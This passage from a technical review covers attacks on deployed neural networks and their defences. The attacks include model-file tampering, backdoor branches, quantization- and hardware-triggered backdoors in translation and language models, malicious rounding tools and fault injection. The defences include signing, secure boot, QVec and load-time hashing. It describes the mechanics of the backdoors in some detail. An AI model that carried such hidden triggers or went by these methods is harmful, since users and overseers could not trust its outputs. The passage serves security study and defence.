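Antivirus software mostly looks for suspicious code, so it has little to recognize in a model file, which is data. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in the models of 54 Android apps and submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. None of the engines reported a problem. *MalModel* describes malware hidden in a model's weights, which VirusTotal also missed and which reduced the model's accuracy by as little as 0.35%. That malware took screenshots and read text messages but did not change the network's decisions,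 so the result shows only that scanners overlook model files.

Operating systems may also check models less strictly than they check programs. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) studied the models that Apple builds into its own systems. In the software they inspected, they found nothing that verified a model's weights when a program loaded the model.

A network with altered weights still returns a score for every picture, whereas a damaged program often crashes. If the attacker changes the weights carefully, nearly all the scores stay the same, so an operator who tests the camera with ordinary pictures will see normal accuracy.

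### Where the attacker can get in

Some devices download their models separately from the rest of the firmware. *AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), HiddenLayer's study of Wyze cameras, reports that the camera fetched its person detector from the manufacturer's server and kept it in a temporary folder. If a device installs such a download without checking where it came from, an attacker who controls the connection can supply a different model.

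An attacker can change the model in storage, for example by rewriting the warehouse camera's flash chip. Li and colleagues point out that some phone apps keep their models in storage that other apps can write to, so a malicious app could find and overwrite them. An attacker can also unpack an app, change its model, repackage it and offer the altered version in an unofficial app store.

An attacker who can intercept a model on its way to the inference software, as in the thefts from phones, can also substitute different weights. The file in flash stays intact, so checking it won't detect the swap.

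The code before and after the model offers another way in, since it prepares the picture and acts on the score.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example on the warehouse camera | What the attacker must know | What a check must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | A network that gives every picture a low person score | The input and output formats | Model file |
| Small weight edit | One reversed sign in the last layer | Which weights matter | Model file |
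| Added module | A detector that lowers the person score when it finds a yellow umbrella | The file format, and where the network begins and ends | Model file |
| Changed preprocessing | Pictures turned upside down before inference | The code that prepares the pictures | Firmware |
| Changed threshold or label | An alarm that needs a score above 100% | Where the firmware keeps the setting | Settings file |

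Replacing the whole model requires the least understanding of the original network. An unusual file format gives little protection, because the tools for writing it may be public. The Wyze cameras use a format from the chip maker Ingenic, and Tracey and colleagues found software online that converts models from common formats into it.

A small weight edit can reverse a decision while leaving other results alone. Suppose the last layer of the camera's network receives two numbers from the earlier layers: a, which is high when the picture contains a human shape, and b, which is high when it looks like an empty yard. The layer calculates

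z = 3a − 2b − 1

and turns z into a person score of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A burglar with a = 1 and b = 0.2 gives z = 1.6 and a score of 83%. An empty yard with a = 0 and b = 0.8 gives z = −2.6 and a score of 7%. If the attacker changes the 3 to −3, the burglar's score falls to 1%, while the empty yard still scores 7%.

A real last layer combines many more numbers, and nobody has labelled what they mean. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, an attack that calculates malicious weights for phone models without training. They consider it hard to find the weights that matter while preserving the model's ordinary results.

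### Sixteen bytes in an Apple model

Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files and related data files from Apple's software for phones, tablets, computers and televisions. In 368 of them, the learned parameters were readable without decryption. Many of the files are duplicates, since Apple often ships identical files on several platforms. The count of 368 is approximate. The team sampled at most 64 kilobytes of each weight file, so they may have missed some readable parameters. The count could also be too high, because 43 of the 281 weight files they classed as readable showed only one repeated value in the sample, which might be padding.

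The team then edited a model that decides whether the phone should group events or show the most recent ones. They overwrote four weights (16 bytes) with extreme values. The model's output switched from grouping to recency with a probability of 100% for seven of eight test inputs, and became a tie for the eighth. In another model, which predicts whether somebody will use a widget, they reversed the signs in 64 bytes of the final layer. The prediction switched from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged" for every test input.

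These edits required much more access than an ordinary app has. Agyemang and colleagues worked on a virtual iPhone that they had jailbroken to remove Apple's restrictions. The models are on a read-only system volume protected by a cryptographic seal, which the device verifies when it starts. The jailbreak let the team suspend the seal and write to the volume until the next restart, which restored the original predictions.

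According to the team, an attacker who gained full control of a running iPhone without a jailbreak could read the models but not rewrite the sealed ones. They argue that someone who controls the start-up process could make the edits permanent, but they did not demonstrate this. They did not repeat the edits on a physical phone or see any of Apple's services act on a changed prediction. They chose not to report the missing check to Apple, because exploiting it requires such extensive control.

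The edit was less subtle than its 16 bytes suggest, because the weight file was only 208 bytes long and the team changed about 8% of it. In a 250-kilobyte person detector, 16 bytes would be less than 0.01%. The edited model also gave the same answer to nearly every test input, which a user might notice. The experiment is good evidence that the system will run altered weights, but it does not show that an attacker can change a large network with 16 bytes and keep its normal accuracy.

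### A branch added to a finished network

DeepPayload preserves normal accuracy by leaving the original weights alone. The attackers convert the compiled model into a graph of operations, find its input and output, and insert a small second network between them. This trigger detector looks for an object the attackers have chosen, and it runs alongside the original network on every picture. The altered model then has to choose between two answers. Programs do this with an if-statement, which neural networks lack, so Li and colleagues built the choice out of ordinary arithmetic:

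y = m × t + (1 − m) × f

Here f is the original network's answer and t is the answer the attacker wants. The switch m is 1 if the trigger detector's score is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original network gives a burglar a person score of 0.92 and the attacker has set t to 0.02. Then y is 0.92 unless the burglar carries the trigger object, which changes it to 0.02. The attacker needs neither the training data nor any knowledge of what the original weights do.

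To train the trigger detector, the team took five photographs of each trigger object and pasted them into about 13,000 public pictures at varying sizes, angles and brightness. In tests on photographs taken by 30 volunteers, the detector recognized an alert icon on a phone screen in 89.3% of the pictures that contained one, a face mask in 73.2% and a handwritten letter T in 58.1%. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 93.5%, but this is the detector's accuracy for the icon across pictures with and without it. The 89.3% matters more for a burglar trying to hide from a camera. If the camera takes ten pictures and the errors are independent, the icon hides the burglar in all ten only 0.893¹⁰ ≈ 32% of the time.

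The extra branch lowered the accuracy of five well-known image classifiers by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, because it sometimes detected a trigger that was not there. It added at most 1.3 milliseconds per picture on a desktop processor and would add more on a microcontroller. The trigger detector has 30,625 parameters, so even with 8-bit weights it would make a 250-kilobyte network about an eighth larger.

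Li and colleagues also tried the attack on 116 Android apps. It succeeded on 54, meaning the app still ran normally with the altered model. One of these apps, which reads banknotes aloud for people with impaired vision, identified a 20-euro note with a handwritten sign on it as 500 Hungarian forints. Of the 62 failures, 34 occurred because the app detected that someone had repackaged it. The rest were mostly compatibility problems, such as unfamiliar file formats, which the team expects attackers could solve. The attack failed on two apps because they converted pictures to integers. Many microcontrollers also use integers, so an attacker would have to adapt the branch for them.

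An auditor who inspects the graph may notice an extra path from input to output, and Li and colleagues suggest scanning models for such structures. Huang and colleagues describe a later attack, BARWM, that adjusts existing weights without changing the structure, so this scan would miss it.

There is little research on such attacks. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) reports only one earlier attempt to plant a backdoor in models from real apps, DeepPayload. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 17 attack papers and classed two, DeepPayload and a study of preprocessing, as attacks on integrity.

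### Changing the code around the model

In *Beyond the Model*, a study of preprocessing, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 517 Android apps with TensorFlow Lite models. Of these, 320 used ML Kit, Google's toolkit for tasks such as face detection. These apps give ML Kit each picture together with its height, width and rotation, and the team inserted code that changed these values. If the app wrongly reports that a picture is upside down, for example, the software turns an upright face upside down and the detector may miss it.

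Sang and colleagues inserted their code into 261 of the 320 apps, or 81.56%. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe all 261 as compromised, but the figure counts every successful insertion, whether or not the app then malfunctioned. Sang and colleagues show two apps in which face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working. They also say that most of the apps in a random sample no longer worked properly, but give neither the size of the sample nor the number of failures, so the share of apps that would give wrong results is unknown.

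This attack requires no knowledge of the network, but people have to install the modified app. It is also crude, because rotating every picture can stop a camera from detecting people but can't easily make it report something specific.

Tracey and colleagues changed the settings that apply after inference. They gained full control of several Wyze cameras, partly through a flaw in the software that handles the Wi-Fi name during set-up. The person detector read its confidence thresholds and category names from two text files. The team edited the thresholds to stop the camera from reporting people, and changed the names to make it report a person as a package.

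The same team also tried to fool the camera without changing its software. When one of them held up a large printed picture of a dog, the person score fell to 0.45, just below the 0.50 needed for an alert. With the dog digitally covered in the same camera image, the score was 0.81. A picture of a car suppressed the person detection completely. But the effect depended on distance and angle, and the team considered these pictures too unreliable for a realistic attack. An edited threshold, by contrast, applies to every image the camera takes.

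A burglar would first have to take over the victim's camera. SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024) reports that the researchers considered their work too impractical to threaten camera owners.

### Signed updates and secure boot

A manufacturer can prevent most of these changes by signing its software, as follows:

1. The manufacturer runs the whole update through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the update produces a different fingerprint.
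2. It signs the fingerprint with a private key that never leaves its own systems.
3. The camera calculates the fingerprint of the update it received and checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. If the check fails, the camera keeps its old software.

The public key does not need to be secret, but the camera must store it where nobody can overwrite it. Otherwise an attacker could install their own key and sign anything. The signature should also cover the preprocessing code, thresholds and category names, because a signature on the model alone would not have detected the edits to Wyze's text files.

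A signature shows who supplied a model and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. If somebody planted a backdoor during training or quantization, the manufacturer will sign the model with the backdoor in it.

An attacker who writes directly to the flash chip bypasses the update software, so the camera also needs secure boot. When the camera starts, a small program fixed in the processor checks the signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole firmware is running. *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge* (Vakulenko, 2020), written for the chip designer Arm, explains how this can protect the model. On a microcontroller, the model is often part of the firmware image, so the check covers it automatically. On a larger device, the model may be a separate file, so the manufacturer has to include the file system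 in the check.

The firmware and the model may come from different companies that update them at different times. Vakulenko recommends giving the device separate, unchangeable keys for verifying models. If the device accepts the model supplier's key only for models, someone who steals that key can replace the person detector but not the firmware.

Signatures do not stop an attacker from installing an old version with a known weakness, because its signature remains valid. Wyze fixed the Wi-Fi flaw in one camera in January 2024, but the team could still exploit the flaw because they had not updated their camera. On a camera without rollback protection, an attacker could bring such a flaw back by reinstalling the earlier firmware.

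To prevent an attacker from reinstalling an older signed model, the device keeps a version counter that can only go up. If the counter is at 7, the device refuses version 5 even with a valid signature. A separately updated model needs its own counter, since an attacker might want to restore an old detector that a particular printed shirt is known to fool. If a new model performs badly and the manufacturer wants to go back to an older one, it has to sign the older model again under a higher version number.

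These protections all fail if the manufacturer leaves the debug port open. Vakulenko warns that such a port can give an attacker access to the whole memory at any time, so the attacker could wait for the checks to finish and then change the weights. Arm's guidelines allow debugging only after an authorized person has unlocked it.

### The gap between checking and use

A check at start-up does not detect changes made afterwards. Suppose the warehouse camera starts in March, verifies its firmware and model, and runs without restarting until September. If an attacker changes the model file in June and makes the inference software reload it, the camera uses the altered weights for three months before the next check. Even an edit that disappears at the next restart may be enough for a burglar, who needs only one night.

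The Apple study exploited this kind of gap. The device had verified its seal at start-up, but after the team suspended the seal, they observed no further checks of the files. Agyemang and colleagues propose hashing each model when a program loads it. They say this would have caught all their edits with little overhead, but they did not build or time such a check.

MMGuard, which Huang and colleagues describe, checks model hashes when an Android app starts. It also scrambles the weights so that the model works only with a key tied to the app. The tool could protect 37 of 43 apps automatically. Together, the two measures added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start-up time, an increase of 50% to 69%. A camera that loads its model once a day could tolerate this delay, but a battery-powered sensor that wakes for every picture might not.

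The device must compare each hash with a value that the attacker can't change, such as one in a signed list. If the correct hash is in an ordinary file next to the model, the attacker can replace both. The checking code also needs protection. Huang and colleagues note that attackers can reverse engineer, repackage or tamper with checks that run inside an app. Agyemang and colleagues' claim that a load-time check would have caught the edits assumes that the check stays intact, but an attacker with the control they had might try to disable it.

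A check at load time can fail if the software reads the file once to calculate its hash and again to run the model, because an attacker can swap the file between the two reads. The device should copy the model into protected memory once, check that copy and run it. This still depends on the memory staying unchanged while the network runs. Repeating the check every hour would keep an altered weight from lasting more than about an hour, but it could miss a change that the attacker reversed before the next check.

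## Backdoors planted before deployment

Signed updates and secure boot do not reveal a backdoor planted before the manufacturer signed the model. The trigger can be an object in the scene, a hardware fault or, most relevant to small devices, the conversion of the model to 8-bit integers.

### Training two behaviours into one network

A backdoored network has to meet two objectives. It must classify ordinary pictures correctly, so that it passes the manufacturer's tests, and it must give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. The attacker combines them in one loss:

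average of L(f(x), y) + λ × average of L(f(x′), y′)

Here f is the network, x is an ordinary picture and y is its correct label. Adding the trigger to x gives x′, y′ is the label the attacker wants for x′, and λ is the weight given to the second objective. For the warehouse camera, x might show a person crossing the yard (y = "person") and x′ the same person with a yellow umbrella (y′ = "no person"). The two objectives rarely conflict, because ordinary pictures rarely contain the trigger.

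An attacker who can't change the loss can get the same effect by adding mislabelled pictures to the training data. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, did this with a well-known method, BadNet. They put a white 3×3-pixel square in the corner of 10% of the training pictures and relabelled them as class 0. With nine unaltered pictures for every altered one, λ was in effect 1/9. On CIFAR-10, the finished network classified 90.8% of unaltered pictures correctly and put 99.8% of pictures with the square into class 0. On German traffic signs, the figures were 96.0% and 99.4%. A manufacturer who tested either network only on unaltered pictures would see just the 90.8% or 96.0% accuracy.

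### Who could plant one

A camera maker might download a public detector, fine-tune it on a supplier's images and use open-source software to convert it for the camera. An attacker at any of these stages could plant a backdoor.

| Who | What they control | What they could plant |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some of the training pictures and labels | A backdoor set off by an object, using mislabelled pictures |
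| Model author | The whole training process, including the loss | The same, or a backdoor that appears only after quantization or on certain hardware |
| Author of the conversion tool | How the tool rounds the weights | A backdoor that the original model never contained |
| Integrator, who assembles the product | The final model, its number format and the chip | Any of these, designed for the exact format and chip |

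### A model that changes when the device maker rounds it

Manufacturers often test a network at full precision on a workstation and quantize it afterwards. A model author can exploit that order by training for three objectives instead of two. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, give the typical loss for such an attack:

L(f(x), y) + α × L(f(x′), y) + β × L(f_Q(x′), y′)

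f_Q is the quantized version of the network, and α and β set how much each objective counts. The middle term trains the full-precision network to answer correctly even when the trigger is present. A tester who walked past with a yellow umbrella would therefore find nothing wrong until after the conversion.

The two versions can disagree because rounding magnifies small differences between weights. Suppose the last layer of the camera's network calculates a number z and reports a person if z is above zero. For a burglar with an umbrella, the ordinary inputs contribute 0.15 to z. Four more inputs are 1 if the picture contains a yellow umbrella and 0 otherwise, and each has its own weight. The conversion rounds weights to the nearest multiple of 0.1.

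| | The four umbrella weights | z at full precision | Weights after conversion | z after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.040, −0.040, 0.040, −0.040 | 0.150 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.15 |
| Attacker's model | 0.049, −0.051, 0.049, −0.051 | 0.146 | 0, −0.1, 0, −0.1 | −0.05 |

The attacker changed no weight by more than 0.011, and z fell by only 0.004 at full precision. After conversion, z is 0.20 lower, and the camera misses the burglar. Without an umbrella, the four inputs are zero, so the two models give the same answers in both formats. A real 8-bit network has finer steps than this example, so the attacker has to coordinate the rounding of many more weights.

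### Friend and foe reversed in translation

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, found such weights for two public translation models, each with just over a billion parameters. They chose models that a soldier might run on a handheld device without a network connection. The method has three stages:

1. They trained the model on 2,000 English–Ukrainian sentence pairs in which the translation swapped words such as "enemy" and "ally".
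2. For each weight, they calculated the interval of values that rounds to the same stored number. In the example above, everything between −0.15 and −0.05 becomes −0.1.
3. They trained the model again on correct translations. Whenever a weight left its interval, they moved it back to the edge.

The third stage repairs the full-precision model without changing its quantized version. It uses the clip operation from projected gradient descent, but on weights instead of pixels. Quantization alone switches the behaviour on, so the input needs no trigger.

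| Model | Format | Friend-and-foe terms inverted | Translation quality (BLEU, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 16-bit | 0% | 22.9 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 55.96% | 17.3 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit (NF4) | 82.27% | 17.2 |
| M2M100 | 16-bit | 0% | 33.4 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83.32% | 27.1 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit (NF4) | 85.02% | 31.3 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference. In the worst case, M2M100 at 4 bits, BLEU fell by only about 2 points even though the model inverted 85% of the terms. A tester who checked only overall quality could easily mistake that drop for ordinary rounding loss.

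The test and training sentences came from the same templates and used a small military vocabulary, which may have made the swaps easier to learn. Dardini and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. In a second experiment, the 8-bit NLLB model inverted 84.0% of the terms instead of 56.0%, so the results are weak evidence about which format is riskier. The researchers report that the attack also lowered BLEU scores by 5 to 6 points at full precision.

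Unlike an integrator, an outsider who publishes a model has to guess which format its users will choose. An attack prepared for 8 bits still inverted 46.3% of the terms when the team converted NLLB to NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced steps, but only 5.1% in two other 4-bit formats. For M2M100, the rate was about 5% to 6% in all three. Choosing an unexpected format can therefore disable a backdoor, but not reliably. When the team left the word representations and output layer out of the repair, the rate for NLLB in NF4 rose to 71.8%.

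### Rounding controlled by the conversion tool

In the attacks described so far, the model author prepares the weights and the manufacturer's own tool rounds them normally. Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead change the tool and leave the original model unaltered. Their attack, QURA, replaces the code that decides whether each weight rounds up or down. An attacker could hide the replacement code in an open-source library or publish it in a malicious package with a name similar to that of a legitimate one.

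A normal tool rounds a weight of 5.43 steps to 5, but QURA may round it to 6. One such change makes little difference, but even a 250-kilobyte network has roughly 250,000 weights to round.

QURA makes these choices while the customer converts the model. Conversion tools commonly ask for a small set of sample pictures to measure the range of the activations, and QURA uses the same pictures. It first calculates a small patch that pushes the model towards the attacker's label. For each weight, it works out which rounding direction helps the backdoor and which preserves accuracy. If the two directions match, it rounds that way. Where they conflict, it rounds in the backdoor's favour only the weights that help the backdoor most for the least loss of accuracy, and it optimizes the rest for accuracy. In the image tests, it favoured the backdoor for 3% of the conflicting weights at 4 bits and 20%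 at 8 bits.

The trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel patch for the CIFAR pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, and the phrase "kidding me!" for text. The table's accuracy columns compare normal conversion with conversion by QURA.

| Model and task | 4-bit accuracy | 4-bit attack success | 8-bit accuracy | 8-bit attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.6% → 91.4% | 87.8% | 92.1% → 88.9% | 35.1% |
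| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% → 89.7% | 99.9% | 91.1% → 90.5% | 61.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 64.1% → 63.2% | 100% | 65.4% → 65.0% | 83.6% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% → 97.3% | 99.99% | 97.5% → 97.2% | 99.2% |
| BERT, film reviews | 85.3% → 84.9% | 100% | 85.9% → 85.1% | 99.2% |

The steps are about 18 times finer at 8 bits than at 4 bits, so each rounding choice moves a weight much less. Among the 8-bit image classifiers, only the vision transformer combined an attack success rate above 90% with nearly normal accuracy. An 8-bit convolutional network like the warehouse camera's would probably be a harder target. But the smallest microcontrollers may need 4-bit or 2-bit networks, where QURA works better.

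A manufacturer who keeps the original model can compare it with the converted one to find weights that weren't rounded to the nearest value. Rounding to the nearest value moves a weight by at most half a step, while rounding 5.43 up to 6 moves it by 0.57. A larger move doesn't prove an attack, because some legitimate tools also round weights to a farther value to improve accuracy.

### Scanning for backdoors after conversion

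Pandey and Ye tested five backdoor defences on their two BadNet models in 32-bit, 8-bit and simulated 4-bit form. Only Neural Cleanse found anything.

| Model | Format | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Found by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | No |
| Traffic signs | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Yes |
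| Traffic signs | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | No |
| Traffic signs | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Yes |

The other four defences look for odd patterns in the network's activations, for answers that stay the same when pictures are blended together, or for neurons that ordinary pictures rarely use. They missed the backdoor even at 32 bits, so the test doesn't show how quantization affects them. The main result, that 8-bit conversion reduced detection by all five defences to zero, therefore depends on one defence and two models.

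Neural Cleanse searches, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to every picture. The attacker's label stands out because the network has already learned a small patch for it. In the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, the pixel values of the patch for that label summed to 215.6, against a median of 282.1 for all labels. In the 8-bit version, the sum was 27.9 for every label, so the attacker's label did not stand out.

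Pandey and Ye attribute the failure to the same gradient masking that stops some adversarial attacks on quantized networks. Ten identical results suggest that the search received no usable gradient. If so, a defender could convert the stored integers back to approximate real values, as the researchers who attacked SafetyCore did, and run the search on those. The simulated 4-bit models used approximate real values, and Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. It failed on the CIFAR-10 model, but the 4-bit conversion had also ruined that model's accuracy.

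An attacker can also design the trigger to avoid detection. Neural Cleanse flagged most of the basic QURA models, but when Chen and colleagues changed how they generated the trigger patch, the attacker's label scored below the detector's alarm threshold in every case.

Pandey and Ye recommend scanning models before quantization. This is sensible for ordinary backdoors, but it misses those that quantization creates or activates.

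### Pushing weights back across the boundary

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a way to remove a backdoor that quantization would switch on. Their method, QVec, borrows from task arithmetic, which treats the difference between two versions of a network as a skill that one can add or subtract. If W stands for the original weights and Q(W) for the quantized ones, the defender calculates

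δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − αδ

and then quantizes W′ instead of W. This moves every weight a little away from the value it was about to round to.

In the umbrella example, −0.051 would have rounded to −0.1, so δ is −0.049. With α = 0.3, the corrected weight is −0.0363, which rounds to 0. The weight 0.049 becomes 0.0637 and rounds to 0.1. After conversion, z is 0.35 instead of −0.05, and the camera detects the burglar. The attacker had left the weights close to rounding boundaries, so a small correction changed how they rounded. The correction also moves harmless weights across nearby boundaries. If weights were spread evenly between the steps, about 23% of them would round the other way at α = 0.3, which may explain why the method loses some accuracy.

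QVec cut one attack's success rate against an 8-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 98.2% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. LAC, an earlier defence that adjusts the quantization process, left the success rate at 9.2% but achieved 93.4% accuracy. QVec did worse on 4-bit versions of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, where two attacks still succeeded 9% to 18% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 1% to 5% under LAC.

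The defender has to choose α by trying several values and discarding those that lower accuracy too much. From the rest, Yang and colleagues select the value with the lowest attack success rate. Measuring that rate requires pictures containing the trigger, but under their threat model, the defender has none, so a real defender might choose a worse value. In one 4-bit test, no value met the stricter accuracy limit, so the model stayed unprotected.

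QVec isn't meant for ordinary backdoors, which are already active at full precision. It also cannot stop QURA, because a malicious tool sets the rounding after the defender has corrected the weights.

### When the machine is the condition

*Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a backdoor that depends on the machine running the model. CertiK connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to an altered version of the Qwen language model and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The Calculator app opened when the model ran on a Mac, but when it ran on a server with an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, Codex only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had the same hash.

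The A100 and the Mac handle extremely small numbers differently. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ correctly gave 2⁻¹²⁹ on the A100 but gave zero on the Mac in all 4,096 trials. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that such a number can act as a gate inside the model, switching part of a calculation on or off. CertiK first trained the model to request the Calculator, then trained a gate to suppress the request. The gate works on the A100, but its value becomes zero on the Mac, so the request goes through.

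A related attack is triggered by the hardware the model runs on, rather than by a particular greeting. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of tests on an A100, the target, but only 15.7% on an H200, which represented an auditor's machine. Before this training, the rate was 11.8%. In a simpler version of the attack, removing the smallest 10% of the weights almost completely destroyed the backdoor, although an attacker who expected this might get around it.

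Image classifiers are vulnerable too. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) made classifiers label a chosen picture differently depending on which of two Nvidia processors ran them, with success rates of at least 94% for almost all pairs of processors. But the attacker must choose the picture in advance and the device must receive almost exactly the same pixels, so a burglar could not trigger the backdoor by walking past a camera. One extra training step on clean data removed at least 94% of the backdoors.

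These attacks exploit floating-point arithmetic. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, and 8-bit integers have no extremely small values that one chip might treat as zero. The warehouse camera is therefore less exposed than a laptop or an edge computer that runs its model in floating point.

### Testing the model that the device will run

The manufacturer should test the final converted model on the hardware and inference software that customers will use. Dardini and colleagues say that this would have exposed the unwanted behaviour in all their experiments. However, they knew to check whether the model swapped friends and enemies. A camera maker wouldn't know to include a yellow umbrella in its tests if that were the trigger.

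Comparing individual answers is more informative than comparing overall accuracy. The manufacturer can run the same 10,000 pictures through the original model and the finished camera, then look at every picture on which they disagree. Ordinary rounding should mostly affect borderline cases. If the camera misses several people whom the original model detected with high confidence, and all of them are carrying umbrellas, the manufacturer should investigate. The test pictures should cover a wide range of clothes and objects, because the comparison can only expose this backdoor if some of them include umbrellas. The manufacturer still needs to scan the original model for ordinary backdoors, which the comparison cannot reveal because both versions give the same wrong answer.

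The manufacturer should then sign the exact file it tested. If a supplier converts the model again with a different tool or number format, this produces new weights that nobody has tested.

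## Forcing errors by disturbing the hardware

An attacker can cause a camera to give a wrong answer by making its chip miscalculate, even if the camera is running the exact file that the manufacturer tested and signed. Chips work reliably only within certain limits of voltage, timing and electromagnetic noise. In fault injection, the attacker pushes the chip past one of these limits, often for less than a millionth of a second.

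### Five ways to cause a fault

In a voltage glitch, the attacker briefly short-circuits the chip's power supply. In a clock glitch, they disturb the regular signal that sets the chip's pace, so that one step begins before the previous one has finished. Attackers can also hold a small coil over the chip and send a sharp pulse of current through it, which induces stray currents in the chip's wiring. They can also aim a laser at the bare silicon. Rowhammer needs only software, in which a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

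| Method | How close the attacker must get | Equipment | Precision | Damage to the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | Wires on the power supply | A cheap glitching board | Good timing, but the whole chip feels the dip | Opened case, possible crashes |
| Clock glitch | Wires on the clock signal | A cheap glitching board | Can hit a single step | Opened case, possible crashes |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A coil within millimetres of the chip | A pulse generator and a positioning table | Good timing, and one region of the chip | Possible crashes, but the chip's package stays closed |
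| Laser | A clear view of the silicon | A specialised laboratory | A few micrometres | Opened chip package |
| Rowhammer | A program running on the device | None | Only bits in weak memory cells | Altered data until the device reloads them |

Most of these attacks are affordable. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) cites an earlier survey which found that about $1,000 of equipment is enough to repeat many of them. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) moved their coil with a hobbyist's 3D printer, after replacing the print head with a pulse generator.

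Rowhammer affects DRAM, the main memory of phones and computers, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the memory renews it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Opening a row of cells makes the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster, and after enough repetitions a weak cell loses its charge before the next renewal. Newer memory chips detect heavily used rows and renew their neighbours early. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers overwhelm this protection by accessing decoy rows as well. The warehouse camera is probably immune, because small microcontrollers usually have flash and SRAM instead of DRAM.

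### Skipped instructions

A fault can make the processor skip an instruction. For example, the camera turns its last result z into a person score of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the program has to reverse the sign of z. *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models* describes an experiment in which a laser made a microcontroller skip this step. A burglar with z = 1.6 would then score 17% instead of 83%, and the alarm would stay silent. An empty yard with z = −2.6 would score 93% instead of 7%.

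The same experiment made a neuron always output zero. The neuron used ReLU, a function that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the number is positive, the program copies it to the output and then jumps past the line that writes a zero. The laser made the processor skip that jump, so the program overwrote the copied number with zero. The attacked layer in these networks had only 12 neurons. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* notes that the laser attack needed 5 to 15 faults to change the network's answer, and worked less well on networks with more neurons.

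A single fault is more useful to attackers near the end of the network. Many classifiers end with softmax, which adds up the values for all the classes and divides each value by the total. In 2022, Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino used a clock glitch to end this addition after the first class, which made the network assign every input to that class. If a camera's first class were "no person", it would miss everyone for as long as the attacker kept glitching it.

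Commercial accelerators are vulnerable too. In another experiment in the same paper, 21% of electromagnetic pulses caused repeatable misclassifications on an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, although the attackers knew nothing about its internal design.

### Flipped bits

A fault can also change a value, and the harm depends on how the device stores its numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits e and 23 fraction bits m, which together mean

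value = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × 1.m

For a weight of 0.5, the stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping its top bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Anything the network adds to this number has almost no effect on the sum.

An 8-bit network with a scale of 1/128 stores a weight of 0.5 as 64, or 01000000. Flipping the top bit gives 11000000, which represents −64, so the weight becomes −0.5. That is a serious error for one weight, but the contributions of other weights can still offset it.

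Floating-point numbers can fail in a worse way by becoming NaN ("not a number"), which happens when all eight exponent bits become 1 and the fraction is not zero. Adding anything to NaN gives NaN, so a single such weight can spread NaN through the layers and leave the network without a usable answer.

### One pulse at a memory chip

Breier and colleagues measured how number formats affect the image classifiers ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11. They stored each one as 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and as 8-bit and 4-bit integers. Their memory chip held only 4 megabytes, so they loaded one piece of a network at a time, fired a single 300-volt pulse at the chip, and put the damaged piece back into the network. They then ran the network on a graphics card, using 4,096 pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They tested 352 damaged networks in total.

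The pulse changed about 6% to 7.5% of the bits, whatever the format. Nearly all the floating-point networks fell to about 0.1% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. On average, 1.27% of the 32-bit weights in a damaged piece became NaN. The integer networks did better, but the results for the 8-bit versions depended heavily on which piece the pulse hit:

| 8-bit network | Pieces | Accuracy before | First piece hit | Middle piece hit | Last piece hit |
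|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |
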